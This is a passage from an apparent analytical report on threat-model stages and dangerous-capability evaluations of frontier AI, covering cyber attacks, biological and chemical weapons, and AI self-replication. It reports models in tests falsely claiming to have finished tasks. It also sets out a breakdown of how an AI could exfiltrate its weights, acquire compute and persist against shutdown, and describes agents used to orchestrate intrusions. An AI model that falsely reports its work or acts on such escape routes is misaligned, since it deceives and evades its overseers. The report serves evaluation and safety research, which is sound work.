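After identifying the bottlenecks, the DeepMind team looked for ways to test them. Its framework calls for several measures of the effort an attack takes: how long the AI system takes compared with a human, how reliably it succeeds, how much expertise its user still needs, and whether it can repeat the task against many targets. For the tests, the team used 50 unpublished challenges from a private library at Pattern Labs, which were unlikely to have appeared in a model's training data. Each was a capture-the-flag exercise,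 in which the solver has to find a hidden piece of text. Some involved flaws in a single service or machine, some required the solver to avoid detection, and others took place across a simulated network.

The final step is to run the tests and combine the measurements into a "cost differential score" for the model. However, the paper's main results are success rates and a heatmap of possible savings at each stage, rather than this score. A success rate alone isn't enough to calculate how many days of work an attacker would save.

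### Eleven solved challenges

The team tested an experimental version of Gemini 2.0 Flash, which could issue up to 30 commands per challenge. It solved 11 of the 50 challenges: both trivial ones, 4 of the 8 easy ones, 4 of the 28 medium ones and 1 of the 12 hard ones. Rodriguez and colleagues judged that the model couldn't give attackers breakthrough capabilities, and that frontier AI at the time mainly increased attackers' speed and scale.

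They also reported success rates for four groups of skills. If each challenge belongs to just one group, only one set of whole numbers matches their percentages.

| Skill | Solved | Success rate | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Operational security | 6 of 15 | 40% | 16% to 68% |
| Malware development | 3 of 10 | 30% | 7% to 65% |
| Information gathering and reconnaissance | 1 of 9 | 11.11% | 0.3% to 48% |
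| Vulnerability exploitation | 1 of 16 | 6.25% | 0.2% to 30% |

The confidence interval is roughly the range of true success rates compatible with the count, if the challenges are a random sample of similar tasks. The scores for reconnaissance and exploitation would each have doubled with one more solved challenge. If the model were equally good at operational security and exploitation, a gap as wide as the one between them would arise by chance about 4% of the time. Even the 4% figure overstates the evidence for a real difference, because this is the widest gap among six possible pairs. Difficulty may also have affected the scores. The model solved 6 of the 10 challenges in the two lower difficulty levels and 5 of the 40 in the two upper ones, so a group with more easy challenges would tend to score higher whatever skill it tested.

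The team grouped the challenges by skill and mapped the skills onto stages. Operational security, which includes avoiding discovery and hiding who is responsible, matters mainly during installation and command and control. The 40% isn't the model's chance of completing either stage, because a stage requires more than one skill.

Rodriguez and colleagues suggest that the model did better at operational security because those challenges depended less on long sequences of exact syntax. In other challenges, the model often got a command's options wrong, invented parameters or kept trying small variations on an idea that had already failed. If this explanation is right, the scores partly reflect the format of the tasks. The differences between skills could disappear once models stopped making these syntax errors, even if the stages remained just as hard for human attackers.

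The paper also says AI shows significant potential in reconnaissance, evasion and persistence (keeping access once inside), phases that tests often neglect. The scores somewhat support this for evasion. For reconnaissance, one success in nine is weak evidence, and the better evidence is that attackers in Google's records were already using AI for it.

All these scores are now out of date. *AI agents put offensive cyber within reach of novices* (Sperisen, Aguirre and colleagues, 2026), written for the research organisation RAND, reports that the AI of April 2026 made offensive capabilities much more widely available than the language models of 2025 did, even to people without special expertise. An earlier RAND study had found no statistically significant uplift.

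### Knowing the tactics and using them

In *OCCULT*, MITRE's own researchers designed tests around the tactics of real attackers (Kouremetis, Dotter and colleagues, 2025). They want to move beyond all-or-nothing exercises such as capture-the-flag, which come from security education, and to relate results to realistic threats. SC Media quotes them as saying that offensive operations have historically needed "highly educated computer operators", teams from many disciplines and a sponsor with ample resources. To find out which of those people an AI system could replace, an assessor has to test the parts of their work separately.

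OCCULT has three very different benchmarks. The Threat Actor Competency Test for LLMs (TACTL) consists of multiple-choice questions about offensive operations. DeepSeek-R1, from the Chinese company DeepSeek, was the first model to answer over 90% of them correctly. In CyberLayer, MITRE's simulation of attack and defence, language models act as the attacker. Meta's Llama and Mistral's Mixtral models did markedly better in it than earlier models.

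No one can convert a 90% exam score into a success rate for any stage of an attack. Rodriguez and colleagues point out that it is hard to write questions that accurately reflect offensive work and that a model can't answer from memory. The exam may still be informative about uplift, since a model that knows the material could advise a person who types the commands.

### Matching stages to company thresholds

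In guidance from February 2026, the Frontier Model Forum says that each scenario in a company's threat modelling should specify the actor, the flaws the actor exploits, the actor's techniques, the stages of the kill chain and the likely damage. The company then marks the points at which AI help would be necessary or a great advantage. The Forum warns that these bottlenecks may occur at any stage. Google's survey supports this, since every stage was a bottleneck in at least two of the thirteen attacks.

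The Forum is more tentative about linking scenarios to tests, which it only asks companies to consider. In its example, a company relates the feasibility of a threat to its model's performance on benchmarks such as SWE-bench Verified, in which models fix problems in open-source software. This is a general programming test and is not specific to any stage of an attack. A model that does well on it will probably be better at weaponization than one that does badly, but the score doesn't show whether the model can avoid detection or navigate a network.

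Some thresholds suit stage tests better than others. Amazon's threshold covers help with discovering valuable new vulnerabilities and automating their exploitation. These tasks are only part of the attack chain, so a test of that part gives direct evidence about the threshold. Meta's first cyber threshold is the automated compromise of a well-protected corporate network from end to end. High scores at all seven stages would not show that a model can do this, because it also has to get from each stage to the next.

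Failure at one stage is much stronger evidence about Meta's threshold than about Amazon's. If no human takes part, nobody can step in when the model can't do something. A stage that the model always fails and can't avoid is then a blocking set, as it is for the defender, unless the model can buy the missing piece or get it from another AI system.

### Attacks that skip and repeat stages

Rees warns students that the ATT&CK matrix is "not a strict timeline", since attackers in real intrusions skip columns, go back, and may carry out discovery five times. Even DeepMind's basket contains an attack that fits the kill chain poorly, because a denial-of-service attacker can flood a website with traffic without installing anything on it.

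Repetition affects how well a stage score predicts the success of the whole attack. Suppose a model succeeds at discovery, the tactic of learning about a network from inside, in 80% of tests, and an intrusion requires five rounds of it. If the rounds are independent and one failure ends the attack, the chance of getting through all five is 0.8⁵, or about 0.33. If the model can retry a failed round once, the chance per round rises to 0.96 and the chance for all five to about 0.82. The assessor has to judge from the network's defences whether a second attempt is realistic, because the score doesn't measure this.

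A supporter of stage models can reply that an assessor needs them mainly to sort tests and notice gaps, which doesn't depend on the order of events. This reply has some merit. Rodriguez and colleagues mapped existing tests to the stages of an attack, which is how they noticed that the tests concentrated on exploitation and neglected evasion and persistence.

That still doesn't make stage scores a reliable forecast. Irregular's *CyScenarioBench*, a working draft from a company that builds tests of this kind, criticises benchmarks of isolated tasks for missing the uncertainty of real campaigns and the way their steps depend on one another. In a stage test, the assessor sets up the starting position, so the model never has to deal with the consequences of its own earlier work, such as a password that opens only some of the machines or an alarm it triggered an hour ago. The network simulations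 in DeepMind's set include some of this difficulty, as do the UK AI Security Institute's cyber ranges, where a model attempts a long attack from start to finish.

### Orchestration

Guru and colleagues found a different limit of ATT&CK. They studied 832 accounts that Anthropic banned between March 2025 and March 2026. For each account, they summarised the activity, extracted the attacker's techniques and matched them to version 18 of the framework. The resulting 13,873 observations covered all 14 tactics in that version and 482 techniques and sub-techniques.

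Every observation fit into the ATT&CK framework. This is weak evidence that the framework is complete, because the team was extracting techniques and wouldn't have recorded a pattern in how an attacker combines them. ATT&CK had no entry for the behaviour that distinguished the most dangerous attackers, which was using an AI system to run a chain of stages, decide what to do next as it went, and act without human intervention.

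The clearest case is a group Anthropic calls GTG-1002, whose spying campaign the company reported in November 2025. The group built software around Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, so that the model could carry out reconnaissance, exploitation, lateral movement and exfiltration as one operation. Anthropic gave the group 100 out of 100 on its own risk scale. Yet the group used 30 techniques across 13 tactics, about as many as dozens of attackers rated medium risk and fewer than several rated low risk. Across all the accounts, the correlation between the breadth of techniques and the risk score was only 0.27.

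Which tactic an account used mattered more than how many techniques it used. The 54 accounts that used Claude for lateral movement had an average risk score of 56.4, against 46.8 for all accounts, and no other technique was as good a predictor. Some of this may be built into the scale, because Guru and colleagues say lateral movement is among the most heavily weighted activities in their scoring. The scale also counts the model's contribution to the harm, so a campaign in which the model did most of the work would score highly partly by design. But the point about GTG-1002 doesn't depend on the scale, because the group broke into government and infrastructure targets in several countries with an ordinary-looking list of techniques.

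MITRE has since added the campaign to its records as *Anthropic AI-orchestrated Campaign (C0062)*. The entry divides the campaign into techniques and files the use of Claude Code to find accounts with high privileges under account discovery. The technique would be the same if a person had typed the queries. Version 20 adds several techniques that target or use AI systems. Rees's list of new entries includes prompt injection, in which an attacker inserts instructions into an AI system's input. MITRE's summary of the release doesn't mention an entry for an AI system that directs a whole operation, so the objection to version 18 still seems to hold, at least in part.

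Adding another numbered technique might not help much anyway, because orchestration is the ability to choose steps and connect them. In a tree, it belongs to the AND nodes rather than to any leaf. Guru and colleagues therefore propose new categories that cut across the existing tactics.

An assessor can test for orchestration without waiting for those categories. She can give the model each stage separately, with the earlier stages already complete, and then start it outside the network with only the final goal. Suppose it succeeds at each of four stages in 90% of the separate tests. If the stages were independent and nothing went wrong between them, it should complete the whole attack about 66% of the time. A result of 20% would suggest that the model has trouble connecting the stages, while 80% would suggest that it can recover from a failure or find a way around it.

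## Stages of biological and chemical weapons development in AI tests

MITRE built ATT&CK from records of real intrusions. Assessors of biological risk have few cases to draw on because bioterrorist attacks have been very rare, as Righetti notes in *Dual-Use AI Capabilities and the Risk of Bioterrorism* (2025), a report for the research organisation GovAI. Their stage models come mostly from specialists working out what an attacker would have to do. A stage can therefore appear in a model because experts expect it to be hard, even if no attacker is known to have got stuck there.

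### Five stages or nine

OpenAI's *GPT-4o System Card* (2024) names five main stages in creating a biological threat: ideation (planning), acquisition, magnification (producing enough of the agent), formulation (putting it into a form the attacker can use) and release. *Biothreat Benchmark Generation Framework for Evaluating Frontier AI Models I* (Ackerman, Behlendorf and colleagues, 2025) uses nine categories and covers only attacks with bacteria.

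| Part of the pathway | OpenAI, 2024 | Ackerman and colleagues, 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Planning | Ideation | Bioweapon determination; target selection; agent determination |
| Getting what the attack requires | Acquisition | Acquisition |
| Making the agent | Magnification | Production |
| Making it usable as a weapon | Formulation | Weaponization |
| Carrying out the attack | Release | Delivery and execution; attack enhancement |
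| Avoiding discovery | No separate stage | Operational security, at every stage |

The columns match only approximately, because similar names can cover different work. In the longer list, for example, acquisition includes finding people and a place to work. The lists differ most on planning and secrecy. OpenAI's list has no obvious place to record whether a model helps an attacker avoid discovery.

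*BioVeil MATRIX* (Provatas, Self and colleagues, 2026) follows the format of ATT&CK, with ten tactics and 22 techniques. It classifies what an AI system does for its user, so its tactics include knowledge extraction and automation as well as scale-up and deployment. Automation covers systems that break a job into parts and coordinate tools, which is close to the orchestration that Guru and colleagues found missing from ATT&CK. Because a system can automate work at any stage, the tactics overlap, as they do in ATT&CK.

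### Where the tests are

Written questions are the easiest way to cover a whole pathway. For GPT-4o, OpenAI and the consultancy Gryphon Scientific wrote questions and marking schemes for tasks at all five stages. OpenAI then randomly assigned experts and novices to answer with help from the internet, from GPT-4o, or from a research version of the model that didn't refuse dangerous questions. It also ran an automated test of troubleshooting and tacit knowledge, the know-how usually learned by doing. GPT-4o scored 69% on this test when OpenAI took the consensus of ten answers to each question.

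OpenAI started with knowledge because access to information seemed the most immediate risk. *Building an early warning system for LLM aided biological threat creation* explains that language models were best at putting together existing text. The company used human participants because a person can reword a request, correct the model's mistakes and ask follow-up questions. This was a reasonable place to start in 2024, but it leaves out what an AI system can do by itself. *ABC-Bench* (2026), a biosecurity benchmark for AI agents, is designed on the principle that assessors should test models with tools, since people now rarely use models only to generate text.

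Laboratory skill gets particular attention because many threat models treat it as the main obstacle. *STREAM (ChemBio)* (2025), a standard for reporting such tests, gives an example of how a developer should explain a test's link to a threat model. In the example, the threat is a small group with modest resources and no more than an undergraduate science degree. The developer assumes that specialised laboratory technique is a major barrier for this group, so a model that gives accessible, PhD-level advice on it would be a concern. The developer therefore tests the model with troubleshooting questions about virology experiments. Because the assumption is stated, a reader who thinks the group would fail for some other reason can see why the score might not matter.

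*A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models* (2026; CBRN stands for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear) also describes a test of the planning stage. In this RAND study, 15 teams were randomly assigned to plan a biological attack using either the internet alone or the internet and a language model. The viability of the plans didn't differ significantly between the groups (p = 0.64). If the models made no difference, chance alone would produce a gap at least as large in about 64% of such studies. But with only 15 teams, the study could have missed a substantial effect, and it used models from the summer of 2023.

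The same work criticises OpenAI and Anthropic for relying on qualitative judgements by expert red teams, without control groups or random assignment. This criticism is too broad in OpenAI's case, because its GPT-4o trial had both.

Written question sets cover weaponization and release, but other kinds of public tests cover these stages much less. Secrecy explains some of the gap. Ackerman and colleagues publish the details of their first five categories but withhold those of the last four, and other assessors presumably also keep their most sensitive tests private. These stages probably get more testing than the public record shows.

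*ABC-Bench* recommends matching tasks to the steps of one pathway, so that an assessor can combine the results to estimate a model's chance of completing the whole pathway. Assessors can't combine existing results this way. For example, a 69% score on troubleshooting questions and marks from a scheme for grading written plans have no common unit, so an assessor can't multiply them at an AND node.

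Some tests score a person's progress through several stages at once. *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) describes a trial in which ten participants worked with the AI model Beam and ten with Kimi K3, without knowing which they had. A specialist graded each final written protocol with a scheme from Nemesys Insights. Fourteen weighted pass-or-fail indicators, spread across the stages, made up 80% of the score, and the other 20% depended on how far the protocol progressed through the sequence. The Beam group had fewer scores above zero and a lower maximum score, but the difference was not statistically significant.

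The report concludes that neither model gives novices material help. Since all 20 participants had an AI model, this conclusion must rest on the poor quality of their protocols rather than on a comparison with people who had only the internet.

### Building the biothreat schema

The nine categories are the top level of the Biothreat Benchmark Generation framework, which Ackerman and colleagues describe in three papers from December 2025. They designed it partly because scattered questions don't show how the parts of a threat are connected. Each category has several *elements*, its main components, and each element has *tasks*, the activities that contribute to it. The levels below tasks are *queries*, things an attacker might need to know, and *prompts*, the exact wording an assessor gives a model.

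The team drafted the upper levels from its own earlier work and the existing literature. Ten biosecurity experts then reviewed the draft, looking especially for omissions and mistaken ideas. The experts' current and former employers included the White House science office, the FBI and several universities. The result was nine categories and 27 elements.

The same experts listed the tasks, starting with the elements they knew best. They were to include only work specific to biological attacks and to choose requirements that would stay the same for at least five years. After merging duplicates, the team had 117 tasks. The experts had tagged these with details such as whether each was essential. The full list is available only to vetted users.

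Ackerman and colleagues call their structure a "schema" because they found during the review that the usual term, "biothreat chain", was misleading. Some elements normally follow one another, but attackers can also return to earlier ones or take alternative routes. For example, the choice of an agent may affect the choice of a target, or the other way round. A chain is a sequential AND, while the schema also allows for OR nodes and loops. However, the schema is still a hierarchy of topics, so assessors have to decide how the tasks combine, as they do with ATT&CK.

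The schema also includes steps that involve little biology, such as selecting a target, keeping the plan secret and increasing an attack's effect through social manipulation. One reason, according to Ackerman and colleagues, is that these steps interact with the technical ones, since different ways of producing an agent call for different security measures. The other is that AI models had given a great deal of operational help in earlier experiments, which the team says it can't describe for confidentiality reasons.

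The stages include the initial decision to pursue a biological weapon because AI could affect intent as well as ability. Someone who believes a model will help them succeed may be more willing to try. This effect is plausible, but scoring the model's answers wouldn't measure it. An assessor would need to know how access to the model changes people's confidence and choices.

### From 2,991 queries to 1,010 prompts

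Seven experts and eight people without a technical background in biology wrote the 2,991 queries. At least three people, including at least one expert, worked on each task. Ackerman and colleagues wanted both groups because a state laboratory and a small terrorist cell would ask different questions. An answer that is useless to a professional may help a beginner a great deal.

The team then cut the set to 1,361 queries. It removed those that were incomprehensible or easy for anyone to answer without AI, merged equivalent queries, and set aside those so specific that they were really prompts. It also removed queries that applied to terrorism in general, saving them for possible use in other benchmarks.

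That last cut limits what the framework can measure. The schema includes operational security because biological attacks depend on it, but much of the knowledge involved is useful for any secret plot. A model that provides only this general knowledge could help an attacker avoid arrest without changing the operational security score.

| Category | Elements | Tasks | Usable queries | Pilot answers above all three lower thresholds |
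|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bioweapon determination | 3 | 15 | 181 | 8.7% |
| Target selection | 2 | 7 | 91 | 12.9% |
| Agent determination | 2 | 8 | 133 | 8.2% |
| Acquisition | 5 | 24 | 279 | 7.7% |
| Production | 4 | 20 | 268 | 9.7% |
| Weaponization | 3 | 10 | 113 | 16.0% |
| Delivery and execution | 4 | 15 | 171 | 14.1% |
| Attack enhancement | 1 | 5 | 30 | 5.6% |
| Operational security | 3 | 13 | 95 | 0.0% |

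The last column is from the pilot test of the finished benchmark. Acquisition and production together make up 40% of the usable queries, while weaponization makes up 8%. These shares reflect how many tasks the experts listed and how many queries remained after the cuts, not each stage's difficulty or importance. An average over all the queries would weight acquisition about two and a half times as heavily as weaponization.

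*Biothreat Benchmark Generation Framework for Evaluating Frontier AI Models II* (Ackerman, Kallenborn and colleagues, 2025) describes how the team then turned this structure into a benchmark. They collected over 7,000 candidate prompts from web-based prompt writing, red-team exercises and existing benchmarks. They then removed duplicates, assessed whether each prompt was "diagnostic" of uplift and checked for quality, which left 1,010 prompts in the Bacterial Biothreat Benchmark (B3).

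A prompt is diagnostic if a person can't easily answer it with ordinary search tools. The information might not be online or might take hours to find, the question might need further analysis, or a search might return a wrong answer. An assessor who uses only diagnostic prompts can look for uplift without recruiting a control group each time, because the team has already established that searching is not enough.

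The filter is a cheap substitute for a trial and works fairly well for a single question. It is less informative about an attack, because an actor may not need the answer or may have a substitute for it, such as a trained accomplice. The filter also has to be repeated as search tools improve, because a prompt that was hard to answer by searching in 2025 may become easier.

### The pilot

Ackerman, Wilson and colleagues (2025), in *Biothreat Benchmark Generation Framework for Evaluating Frontier AI Models III*, tested one open-source model with B3. It refused about 8.1% of the prompts. The team would expect a safe model to refuse most of them, even with techniques for getting around refusals. They don't name the model because it refused so few prompts that publishing its identity might help an attacker.

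Fifteen experts, including microbiologists and specialists in covert operations, rated each answer from 0 to 10 for accuracy, completeness and hazard to the public. (The paper calls the hazard scale "safety", although a high score means danger.) They also rated each answer's novelty and how likely a user would be to accept it. For each answer, the team took the median rating on each scale, discarded ratings far from it and recalculated the median.

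The average answer scored 7.32 for accuracy, 4.75 for completeness and 3.43 for hazard. The team set a cautious threshold of 6 on each scale and a more tolerant one of 8. At the cautious threshold, 87.7% of answers were accurate enough to cause concern, but only 42.3% were complete enough and 17.8% hazardous enough. All three scores reached 6 in 10.0% of answers and 8 in 1.0%, so an accuracy test alone would have made the model look much more dangerous.

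The team combined its measures into letter grades, gave the model a B+ at the cautious threshold and an A− at the tolerant one, and concluded that it currently posed a relatively low biosecurity risk. Averages are an odd basis for judging a catastrophic risk, since a few very good answers might enable an attack by removing the attacker's main obstacle. An assessor would want to know whether the worst 1% of answers covered one complete task or parts of many. The category figures suggest they were scattered over six of the nine categories.

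Ackerman and colleagues also found no drastic differences between categories, and suggest the developer need not aim its safeguards at particular ones. The last column of the table mostly supports them, but weaponization and delivery stand out a little. About 15% of the answers in these two categories were above all three lower thresholds, compared with about 9% in the others. Some gap is expected when the two highest of nine categories are compared with the rest, so this one is a reason to check them in the next model rather than a finding. The zero for operational security is very weak evidence because it seems to be based on only 29 answers.

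Some of the published figures are inconsistent. The paper says the experts could evaluate 942 answers, but its percentages by category fit a total of 1,228. Its report that 124 answers, or 10.1%, exceeded the cautious threshold on a combined risk score also fits 1,228. The larger number may include prompts that the team ran twice with different bacteria.

The upper bound on risk has a more serious mismatch. The team counts an answer towards this bound if it is hazardous, or if it is both accurate and complete. In the bioweapon determination category, 17.9% of answers met the hazard threshold and 32.9% were complete enough, so at most 50.8% could qualify, but the table gives 90.2%. The category figures may count answers that passed on accuracy alone, which would explain why every category gets an F on this measure while the model as a whole gets a C.

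The formula for the combined risk score has a similar problem. The printed version multiplies a term for hazard by a term for accuracy and completeness. Average ratings would then give a score of about 300, but the reported average is 33 and the thresholds are 55 and 70. Adding the terms gives about 35 before small adjustments, so the team probably added them. None of this affects the simpler percentages, but anyone who reuses the scoring should check it first.

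Ackerman and colleagues acknowledge wider limits to the framework. As far as they know, nobody who worked on it has planned or carried out a biological attack, and a real attacker might think of a route they missed. It doesn't cover viruses, automated laboratories, or AI tools that design biological molecules, and it gives little attention to AI agents. They recommend using it alongside red teaming.

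### A scale for escalation

Provatas and colleagues call the framework an important step but criticise it for being "primarily task-centric". They say that it has no explicit scale for how far an answer escalates towards harmful help, and no general account of the life cycle of misuse. Their own scale has four levels:

- 0: the system refuses or redirects the user to something safe
- 1: it gives general educational information
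- 2: it breaks the problem into abstract steps that nobody could carry out as written
- 3: it links its reasoning to tools, or sets out something like a workable process

Provatas and colleagues gave ten kinds of prompt to two AI agents for scientific research and three ordinary chatbots. All 20 of the agents' answers reached level 2 or 3. The chatbots refused in 23 of 30 cases, and their other seven answers were at level 3. The researchers suggest that an agent may divide a forbidden request into parts that each look harmless, but they acknowledge they haven't tested this explanation. The agents might instead have had weaker safety instructions.

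The criticism cites only the first of the three Biothreat Benchmark papers. The third, published five months before *BioVeil MATRIX*, grades answers for hazard and completeness. A completeness score of 10 means the answer has enough detail to carry out the task, so the framework does distinguish vague answers from usable ones. It is also unclear why nine categories that run from the decision to attack to its execution don't amount to a life cycle.

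B3 consists of isolated questions, so it can't record a conversation that escalates from general facts to a workable plan. The four-level scale measures the form of an answer, not its accuracy, so a detailed plan full of errors could reach level 3. An assessor could first check what kind of help the system gave and then have experts rate its quality.

### Chemical weapons

OpenAI's magnification stage has no direct equivalent for chemical agents, because they don't multiply. An attacker has to synthesize the full amount, and scaling that up is a chemical engineering problem. Chemical agents also don't pass from person to person, so the harm depends on how much the attacker makes and how well they deliver it, whereas a small release of a contagious pathogen could in principle grow into an epidemic. The planning, acquisition, weaponization, delivery and secrecy stages can keep the same names,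 though they require different skills.

The Japanese religious group Aum Shinrikyo tried to develop biological and chemical weapons in the early 1990s. Its biological attacks failed, but its chemical attack on the Tokyo subway in March 1995 killed more than a dozen people and injured thousands. Richard Danzig and colleagues interviewed former members and studied both programmes for *Aum Shinrikyo* (2011), a Center for a New American Security report. They judged that chemical weapons are probably easier for terrorists to obtain than biological ones, and that the group's chemical programme was more capable than the subway attack suggested.

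Both programmes failed despite the group's interest, money and educated recruits. The group struggled to produce an effective biological agent and to spread it. It did make chemical weapons, but had difficulty disseminating them too. A test that covered only production would therefore have missed dissemination, which was an obstacle in both programmes.

Danzig and colleagues also found that Aum Shinrikyo's strict hierarchy helped it start and fund the work but distorted how the work developed and how members assessed it. The group continued despite repeated accidents. Bad management is hard to place in a stage model because it can weaken every step at once. However, Aum Shinrikyo is a single case from before modern AI, and it can't show which obstacles a capable model would remove. Better technical advice might have solved some of the group's production problems without making its leaders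 more willing to hear bad news.

Public AI tests cover chemical weapons much less thoroughly than biological ones. The widely used WMDP benchmark, a multiple-choice test of hazardous knowledge, has 1,273 questions on biology and 408 on chemistry. Ackerman and colleagues cover only bacteria. *STREAM (ChemBio)* applies to both fields, but its example threat model is about a biological weapon.

Even assessors who test chemistry may not report its results separately. Provatas and colleagues gave the WMDP biology and chemistry questions to a biomedical model called Biomni-R0, first alone and then as part of an agent with search and other tools. The share of correct answers for the two subjects combined rose from 74.6% to 78.5%. The agent corrected nearly half of the model's mistakes, or roughly 12% of all the questions, so to end only about 4 percentage points higher, it must also have got wrong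 about 8% that the model alone had answered correctly. The chemistry score could therefore have risen or fallen.

### From a stage result to a risk estimate

Righetti examines what a test result for one stage implies about how many people might die. His report covers one scenario, in which an individual or very small group engineers a virus to cause an epidemic. He names three technical barriers that currently make this unlikely: identifying a suitable virus, having the laboratory skill to make it, and planning the operation. For each barrier, he proposes an AI capability that would erode it: Virus Discovery, AI Lab Coach and AI Ops Coach.

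He sets the laboratory threshold so that a trial can test it. AI crosses it by enabling an additional 10% of people with a bachelor's degree in science, technology, engineering or mathematics to complete a specified laboratory task. AI crosses the operational threshold by helping people write attack plans that an expert panel judges "satisfactory". The next table shows how his central estimates change if a future AI system crosses both. Where a cell has three figures, they are for people with a PhD in laboratory biology, other science graduates and everyone else in the model.

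| Quantity | Baseline | Both thresholds crossed |
|---|---|---|
| Number of people | 150,000 / 20 million / 200 million | No change |
| Share able to complete the laboratory stage | 20% / 1% / 0.1% | 40% / 11% / 1% |
| Operational factor | 67% / 33% / 33% | No change |
| People per million who would try in a year | 0.3 / 0.03 / 0.01 | 0.3 / 0.06 / 0.02 |
| Chance that an attack becomes an epidemic | 20% | No change |
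| Deaths if it does | 2.5 million | No change |
| Annual chance of such an epidemic | 0.15% | 1.05% |
| Expected deaths per year | 2,000 | 14,000 |

The trial result changes one number in the model, raising the laboratory figure for science graduates from 1% to 11%. The other changes are Righetti's judgements about what would happen at the same time. Across all three groups, the number of people able to complete the laboratory stage rises about tenfold, from 430,000 to nearly 4.3 million. The chance of an epidemic rises only about sevenfold, because most of the newly capable people don't have a biology PhD, and Righetti thinks people without one are less likely to try.

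Expected deaths come from simulations that draw each quantity from a range, so multiplying the central values in the table doesn't reproduce them exactly. The report labels the operational factor as the share of people who "would still be caught or stopped". That definition would make PhDs more likely to fail than amateurs, and the totals fit better if the factor is the share who get through.

Righetti's model is an AND node, meaning that every step must succeed, and no AI test can measure a few of those steps. A developer can test laboratory skill in a trial, but not how many people would attempt mass murder in a given year. If Righetti's figures for willingness are ten times too high, his estimates of the annual risk are also about ten times too high, however good the trial was. His 90% range for the annual chance of an epidemic is 0.02% to 1.4% at baseline and 0.15% to 13% with AI. Although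 the ranges overlap, the estimated relative increase may still be sound, because a mistake about willingness would affect both estimates in roughly the same way.

Six subject experts and five experienced forecasters reviewed the report and made their own estimates. Their median estimate of the annual chance rose from 0.1% to 0.6%, and expected deaths rose from 2,000 to 8,000. The agreement is only partly reassuring, because the reviewers had read Righetti's case and used his parameters rather than starting from scratch.

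Most tests that developers publish can't be used to estimate how many more people could complete a stage, which is the number required for this staged model. A benchmark grade of B+ or a score on troubleshooting questions, for example, doesn't provide that estimate. *A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models* comes closer to a usable measure. One component of its threshold is reliability, which is how often users with the language model would succeed in both producing and deploying a weapon. No one can measure that directly, but an assessor could report the share of users who complete a safe version of each stage, with and without the language model.

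Righetti calculates that if AI crossed his laboratory and operational thresholds, it would add about 12,000 expected deaths a year, or roughly $100 billion in damage. That would meet the definition of severe harm in OpenAI's safety framework. If AI also helped attackers identify new viruses, his estimate of total expected deaths would rise to 50,000 a year, with a 90% range from 3,000 to 984,000. In all these figures, he assumes no further safeguards and leaves out states, chemical weapons and biological agents that don't spread between people.

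## Breaking down self-replication by AI systems

Righetti had few bioterrorist attacks to learn from, but the assessors who first divided self-replication into steps had no cases, because nobody had seen an AI system copy itself beyond human control. They had to start from the goal and work out what it would require.

In the office theft, the temp supplied the intention and the AI system supplied some of the skill, but in self-replication the AI system may supply both. *Language Models Can Autonomously Hack and Self-Replicate* (Air, Volkov and colleagues, 2026) therefore separates propensity (whether a system tries to replicate) from capability (whether it succeeds if it tries). A system that spreads on its own initiative needs both, so they form an AND node. If a person releases the system and tells it to spread, only the capability is in doubt. In most tests, the assessor measures capability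 by telling the system to replicate.

### METR's first definition

METR, a non-profit organisation that studies what AI systems can do without supervision, proposed an early breakdown in July 2023. It called the ability *autonomous replication and adaptation*. According to Kinniment and colleagues (2023), in *Evaluating Language-Model Agents on Realistic Autonomous Tasks*, a system has this ability to the extent that it can do all of the following by itself:

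- make money
- use money or other resources to get more computing power
- install its own weights and supporting software on new machines, and improve itself

*Weights* are the numbers that training produces, and anyone who has them and suitable hardware can run the model.

The definition doesn't require the system to get its weights out of the developer's computers, because Kinniment and colleagues wanted a threshold that would still limit the risk if the weights were leaked or stolen. The system might then have easy access to its weights, and criminals could retrain it to bring out more of its abilities. In a tree, somebody else would already have completed the leaf "obtain the weights".

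Other groups adapted the idea. *Large language model-powered AI systems achieve self-replication with no human intervention* (Pan, Dai et al., 2025) reports that Anthropic's version puts more emphasis on exploiting security flaws and deceiving people. That version also includes surviving when no human tries to stop the model, which is much easier than surviving when someone does.

### RepliBench

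The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) published a more detailed tree in *RepliBench* in April 2025. It is a modified fault tree, with successful replication at the root and the necessary abilities below it. AISI identified four capabilities that an AI agent would need, then divided each into smaller ones until it could build a test for every one.

This breakdown produced 20 task families, each containing related tasks of varying difficulty. The Institute's summary gives the total number of tasks as 65 in one place and 86 in another. The team ran the tests in an isolated environment and simulated services such as payment processors where it could.

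| Capability | What the agent must do | Results in early 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Obtaining weights | Get its own weights out of a controlled environment | Poor against more realistic defences |
| Obtaining resources | Get the money or computing power to run copies | Good at renting computers and making payments; no success at identity checks |
| Replicating onto compute | Deploy itself on new systems | Poor |
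| Persistence | Keep access to those systems and stay outside human control for long periods | Poor |

AISI tested seven frontier models. The best model, which Air and colleagues identify as Claude 3.7 Sonnet, scored above 50% on 15 of the 20 task families, and on 9 when the team counted only the hardest variants. Scores are pass@10, the chance that at least one of ten attempts succeeds. If the attempts are independent, a 6.7% chance of success per attempt is enough to score 50% on a task.

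A measure that allows repeated attempts is useful for arguing that a model can't do a task, because a model that fails ten times in a row has had a fair chance. It is a poor predictor of what would happen outside the laboratory, because an agent can retry a failed payment but may not get a second attempt after setting off an alarm.

The models' behaviour also affected the scores. Some reported finishing a task without doing anything, some identified the environment as a simulation and refused to continue, and some skipped parts that seemed unethical. A refusal may show that a safeguard works in a test of misuse, but it makes the score too low in a test of what an AI system could do on its own initiative, because it hides the ability being measured.

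### The rogue replication threat model

METR returned to the subject in November 2024 with its rogue replication threat model, which concerns AI agents that acquire resources and evade shutdown. Google DeepMind wrote its own self-proliferation tasks the same year. *The Closing Window* (2026), a paper on how governments could lose the ability to restrain advanced AI, describes the abilities involved in self-replication as acquiring computing power, copying weights to new servers, and adapting to challenges such as shutdown attempts.

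METR and AISI agree on much of the tree:

| Requirement | METR | AISI |
|---|---|---|
| Money or computing power | Required | Required |
| Installing copies on new machines | Required | Required |
| Surviving attempts at shutdown | Added to the 2024 threat model | Part of persistence |
| Getting the weights away from the developer | Not required in the 2023 definition | One of the four capabilities |
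| Adapting to new challenges | Required | No separate branch |

The disagreement about weights could change an assessor's conclusion. If a model always fails to obtain its weights, that failure is a blocking set in AISI's tree, but not in METR's 2023 version, which allows for stolen weights. The failure doesn't matter for an open-weight model, because its developer has already published the weights.

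Adaptation is hard to cover with any set of tests because nobody can write tasks for every challenge an agent might meet. AISI's tasks require some adaptation, but a model could pass them and still fail when a cloud provider changes its rules.

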